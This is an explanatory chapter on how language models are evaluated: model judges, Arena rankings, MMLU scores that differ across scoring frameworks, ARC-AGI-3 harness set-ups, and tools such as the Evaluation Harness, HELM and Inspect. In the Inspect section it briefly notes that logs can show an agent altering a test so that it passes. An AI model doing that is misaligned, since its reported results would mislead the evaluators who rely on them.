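The best argument for model judges is that they usually rank models as people do, in far less time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built Auto Arena, in which models compete and a committee of models discusses the result. Its scores, which used no human votes, had a correlation of 94.5% with Arena's.

Agreement on the ranking is a lower standard than agreement on each answer. A judge that often makes random mistakes will still rank the models correctly after enough contests, just as careless voters would. Such a judge is adequate for a developer deciding which of twenty versions to examine more closely, but much less suitable for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send to a patient.

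LMSYS proposed a more demanding comparison in April 2024, when it introduced a benchmark with a model judge. It counted how many pairs of models the benchmark could separate with non-overlapping confidence intervals, and checked whether the benchmark ranked those pairs in the same order as Arena. A benchmark therefore gets little credit for agreeing with Arena by luck on nearly tied pairs. The comparison still uses Arena's ranking as the standard, so a judge that corrected the voters' errors would score lower.

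A judge can also gather evidence that a voter would not. Arena's search agents look up each claim, which few voters do. In November 2026 Arena reported on judges that click through an application as a user would. Training a model to score well with such a judge raised the model's Arena score by 50 points, enough to win about 57% of votes against the original. The human voters were not part of the training, so their preference shows that this judge had measured something people value.

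Model judges do worst where success depends on expert taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. People also fell well short of 100%, so the labels are partly a matter of opinion, but the models matched them much less often than people did.

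### The choices behind each correction

| Method | Fault it reduces | Choice it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Style control | Votes won by length and formatting | Which features are style and which are quality |
| Factuality ranking | False claims that voters miss | How much truth counts against preference, and whether all errors are equally bad |
| AutoEval | Long waits for votes on new models | Which past voters' tastes to predict |
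| Agent Arena | Verdicts by people with no real task | Which signs of success count, and how much |
| Model judges | Cost and delay | Whose definition of a good answer the judge should apply |

More data would make each of these methods more precise, but someone would still have to make the choices in the last column. An evaluator can leave some of those choices to users by publishing the separate results. A programmer who cares only about finished tasks can already ignore the overall Coding Index and look at task completion, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first at about a quarter of Fable's cost.

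## Open-source evaluation frameworks

Separate benchmark results are more useful if other evaluators can reproduce them, but often they can't. Benchmark designers publish questions and answers, but evaluators also need software to turn each question into a prompt, send it to the model and mark the reply. An evaluation framework does this in a standard way for many benchmarks and models, so evaluators don't each have to write their own software.

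*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* attributes much of the difficulty of evaluation to what it calls the Key Problem. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Evaluators can pay people to mark the answers, have a model mark them, or restrict the possible answers so that a simple program can do it. The last is the most common, usually as multiple-choice questions. Even then, the score depends on how the program reads the model's choice.

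### One model, three MMLU scores

In 2023 Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU's exam questions there than in Meta's own paper. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face staff put the same questions to the same models using three programs: the original code from MMLU's designers at Berkeley, part of Stanford's HELM, and part of EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

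| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

With the Harness, the largest LLaMA model scored 15 points lower and lost first place to Falcon 40B, while the small Falcon model scored 7 to 10 points higher and overtook the small LLaMA. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-NeoX scored close to that with two of the programs and somewhat higher with the third.

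The prompts were nearly identical. The Harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The bigger difference was in the marking. A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the three programs used these probabilities differently:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would have written something else.
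- HELM had the model write its answer and checked whether it was the correct letter. A model that wrote "Zygote" got no credit, even if it gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three.
- The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

HELM's scoring rule is stricter than the original, but scores under the two rules never differed by more than 2.4 points. Each prompt began with five solved examples, which probably taught most of the models to reply with a letter.

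When whole answers are compared, long ones tend to score lower because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer with two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a total probability of 0.09, while one with six tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a total of about 0.047. Averaging over the tokens reverses the result, and the long answer scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.3. But models divide text into tokens differently, so averages per token aren't directly comparable between models. The Harness can instead average over the answer's length in bytes, which is the same for every model.

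The marking rule may not explain the whole gap. Users in a Hugging Face discussion reported that a fault in how the leaderboard's version of the Harness split questions and answers into tokens put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. After two corrections to the code, the scores looked normal to them. Hugging Face did not measure the effects of the marking rule and the token fault separately, so its figures don't show how much each contributed. Contributors to the Harness changed its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model.

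The method of averaging can also change an MMLU score. Suppose a model gets 50% on a subject with 1,500 questions and 90% on one with 100. Its score is 52.5% if every question counts equally and 70% if both subjects count equally. The official MMLU code counts questions equally. In *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), the staff of Hugging Face's leaderboard said they displayed a simple average of the subject scores. *Lessons from the Trenches* reports that this choice changes MMLU results by several percentage points, and that papers often don't specify which average they used.

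### Formats that suit some models better

*Lessons from the Trenches* also compared two ways of asking the school science questions in ARC, a benchmark unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. In the first, the prompt contained only the question, and the program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. In the second, the prompt also listed the answers with letters, and the program compared the probabilities of the letters.

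| Model | Answer text | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B's lead over Falcon-7B is 10 points in one answer format and more than 46 in the other, where the two formats are answer texts and letters. On an easier set of questions, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% with answer texts and 26.5% with letters. Its written output showed that it wasn't following the letter format. If letters had been standard when researchers first tested the model, they might have blamed its training data and spent months working on the wrong problem.

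Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small details of multiple-choice tests can change how models compare with each other.

Many companies don't let outsiders see their models' token probabilities, so evaluators have to ask for a written answer and extract the model's choice from it. This extraction can introduce errors.

### The same model at 100% and 70.3%

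Set-up matters even more for agents, because an agent takes many steps and the software around it controls what it remembers between them. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. Models score higher if they take few actions compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher with the standard set-up, at 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap than Astra, scoring 97.5% with an adapted set-up and 49.8% with the standard one.

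OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and its own brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

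OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the organisation that runs the test found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September for an earlier Astra model at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
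| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A researcher studying whether extra reasoning helps would find a gain of 45 points with one set-up and almost none with the other.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what the test should measure. ARC Prize wants to compare models through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. According to The Decoder, it defended its official scores by arguing that company-specific settings would make comparisons less fair. OpenAI recommends the settings that best match how people use its models. The adapted score is more useful to a company that will use those settings in its own product, while the standard score is more useful for comparing how well models manage with a simple shared memory.

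Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI announced the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%, that looks like a gain of 92 points. When both models are tested with ARC Prize's own set-up, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels each one.

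### The Evaluation Harness and repeatability

The Harness is mainly a tool for making tests repeatable. EleutherAI's developers don't tell users which benchmarks matter, but they do provide a default way of running each one. The program can ask a model for three things:

- the probability of a given text after a given prompt, which it uses for many multiple-choice tests
- the probability of a whole document, which shows how well the model predicts ordinary text
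- a written reply up to a stopping point, from which filters then extract the answer

Each task has a short configuration file that gives the source of the questions, the prompt, the possible answers, the marking rule and a version number. The ARC comparison required changes to only a couple of lines. An evaluator can therefore describe a test exactly by giving its configuration file and the version of the Harness, as many users now do when they report results. *Lessons from the Trenches* describes nothing closer to a common reporting format, and it calls for researchers to agree on fuller standards. Until they do, it advises them to publish their code, prompts and model outputs, and to copy scores from other papers only if they can verify that the same code produced them.

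Someone still has to choose the defaults. If the people who train models agree on a procedure, the Harness uses it, even over the benchmark's official code. EleutherAI does this because many companies don't release their models in the form they tested, so outsiders can compare other models with the published scores only by copying the procedure. But this gives companies a large say in how their own models are tested.

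### HELM and breadth

The original version of Stanford's HELM, released in 2022, measured accuracy and six other things: whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, how well it handled altered wording, fairness, bias, toxic language and efficiency.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) later dealt with the confusion over MMLU by introducing a leaderboard with simple, standardised prompts and separate results for all 57 subjects. The leaderboard also published every prompt and answer, so a reader can check whether a model got a question wrong or wrote the answer in the wrong form. A shared prompt makes the comparison consistent but not necessarily fair. In the ARC experiment, every model got the same letter format, which hid most of what GPT-NeoX could do.

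### Inspect and agents

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released its framework Inspect in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and, where they exist, the correct answers. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer, which can be a single prompt or an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer marks the answer, for example by matching text, running a program or using a model as a judge.

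Separating the dataset, solver and scorer makes set-ups easier to compare. An evaluator can replace only the solver, much as ARC Prize did when it ran one model with two kinds of memory. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the solver caused the difference.

Inspect also logs each run, including the model's messages, tool calls and scores, and has a viewer for reading the logs. Of the four frameworks, it helps evaluators most with the close reading people do when forming their own impression of a model. Evaluators can see from a log that an agent altered a test to pass it, or that it ran out of tokens before answering, as happened in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI. The Harness can also save individual answers, and can run a test on a few questions first so evaluators can look for faults before paying for the full run.

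### Arena-Rank and votes

Arena-Rank, the free package Arena uses to calculate its leaderboards, works with human votes, whereas the other frameworks score test answers. It fits the Bradley-Terry model, with or without style control. It prepares the votes and fits the scores in separate steps, so a researcher can apply several ranking methods to the same votes and compare the results. The package works for any kind of contest, and its examples include professional basketball and the video game Super Smash Bros.

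The package can't show what voters meant by "better" or whether they noticed a mistake. Arena states in its policy that anyone can audit the ranking, but outsiders can't use the package to fully recalculate the current leaderboard because the company publishes only part of its data.

### Error bars in practice

The Harness reports a standard error with each score by default, because its developers found that people seldom calculate one if it takes extra work. The coding test HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4.6 points. A 2-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

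That margin estimates how much the score would change with a different sample of similar problems. To find out how much it would change if the same model were run on the same test again, evaluators have to repeat the test. *Lessons from the Trenches* shows results on the science test GPQA from one run and from ten, and they suggest very different conclusions about which models are better.

Saved answers make comparisons between models more precise. Suppose model A solves 150 HumanEval problems and model B solves 144. If A solves everything B does and six more, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. If A solves 16 problems that B misses and B solves 10 that A misses, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The total scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the answers to individual problems.

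Arena, which ranks models by votes, now shows uncertainty by giving each model its own rank along with the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. For example, if two models score 1,500 and 1,496, each with a margin of 5 points, and the next model is far behind, they are listed first and second, but both have a range from first to second.

None of these margins includes the uncertainty from the choice of set-up. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on ARC with a margin of 2.9 points in one format, and 72.4% with a margin of 2.6 points in the other. Each margin is correct for its own format, but a reader who saw only one would badly underestimate the uncertainty about how well the model knows school science. The Harness can run the same task with many prompts, and the spread of those scores better reflects that uncertainty.

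### Shared tools and shared mistakes

A fault in shared software affects everyone who uses it. The token fault affected LLaMA models across a leaderboard, and the Harness's default length limit cut off some models' reasoning on GSM8K for anyone who didn't change it. Developers can also train models to fit a common format. *Lessons from the Trenches* reports that people did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, matching even the markers that particular versions of the Harness put between parts of the prompt. Those models could rise in the ranking without becoming more capable.

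Private software has faults too, and outsiders have little chance of finding them. Hugging Face could explain the LLaMA scores because all three MMLU programs were public, and the Harness's contributors could correct their program for every user at once. Version numbers then help readers tell which results came from the faulty code. But the correction doesn't change scores that people have already copied into papers and slides.

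The MMLU case also shows why it helps to have more than one framework. If the Harness had been the only one, its 48.8% would have looked repeatable. Before an important decision, an evaluator can run the test with two independently written programs and investigate any large difference. Agreement between the programs is weaker evidence, because both may use the same faulty answer key or ask the same unsuitable questions.

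### What the evaluator has to supply

*Lessons from the Trenches* does not discuss validity in detail, and its software can't make up for the omission. A configuration file can specify the prompt and the scoring rule exactly without defining the ability the test is meant to measure.

Without that explanation, an evaluator can't tell which of two repeatable scores to use. If MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, a model that knows the answer but doesn't reply with a letter should get credit. If it is meant to measure how well a model answers questions in a required form, HELM's stricter rule makes more sense. *Lessons from the Trenches* cites evidence that comparing probabilities and reading written answers can give different results even on the same kind of multiple-choice test. A framework can reveal the difference by running both, but the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test to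 decide which result is closer to the ability in question.

A hospital, for example, could test a model on MMLU's medical questions in two frameworks, get the same score from both with a narrow margin of error, and read every answer in the logs. It would then know how well the model answers those exam questions. To find out whether the model can summarise a patient's notes safely, the hospital would need to have doctors check summaries the model had written.
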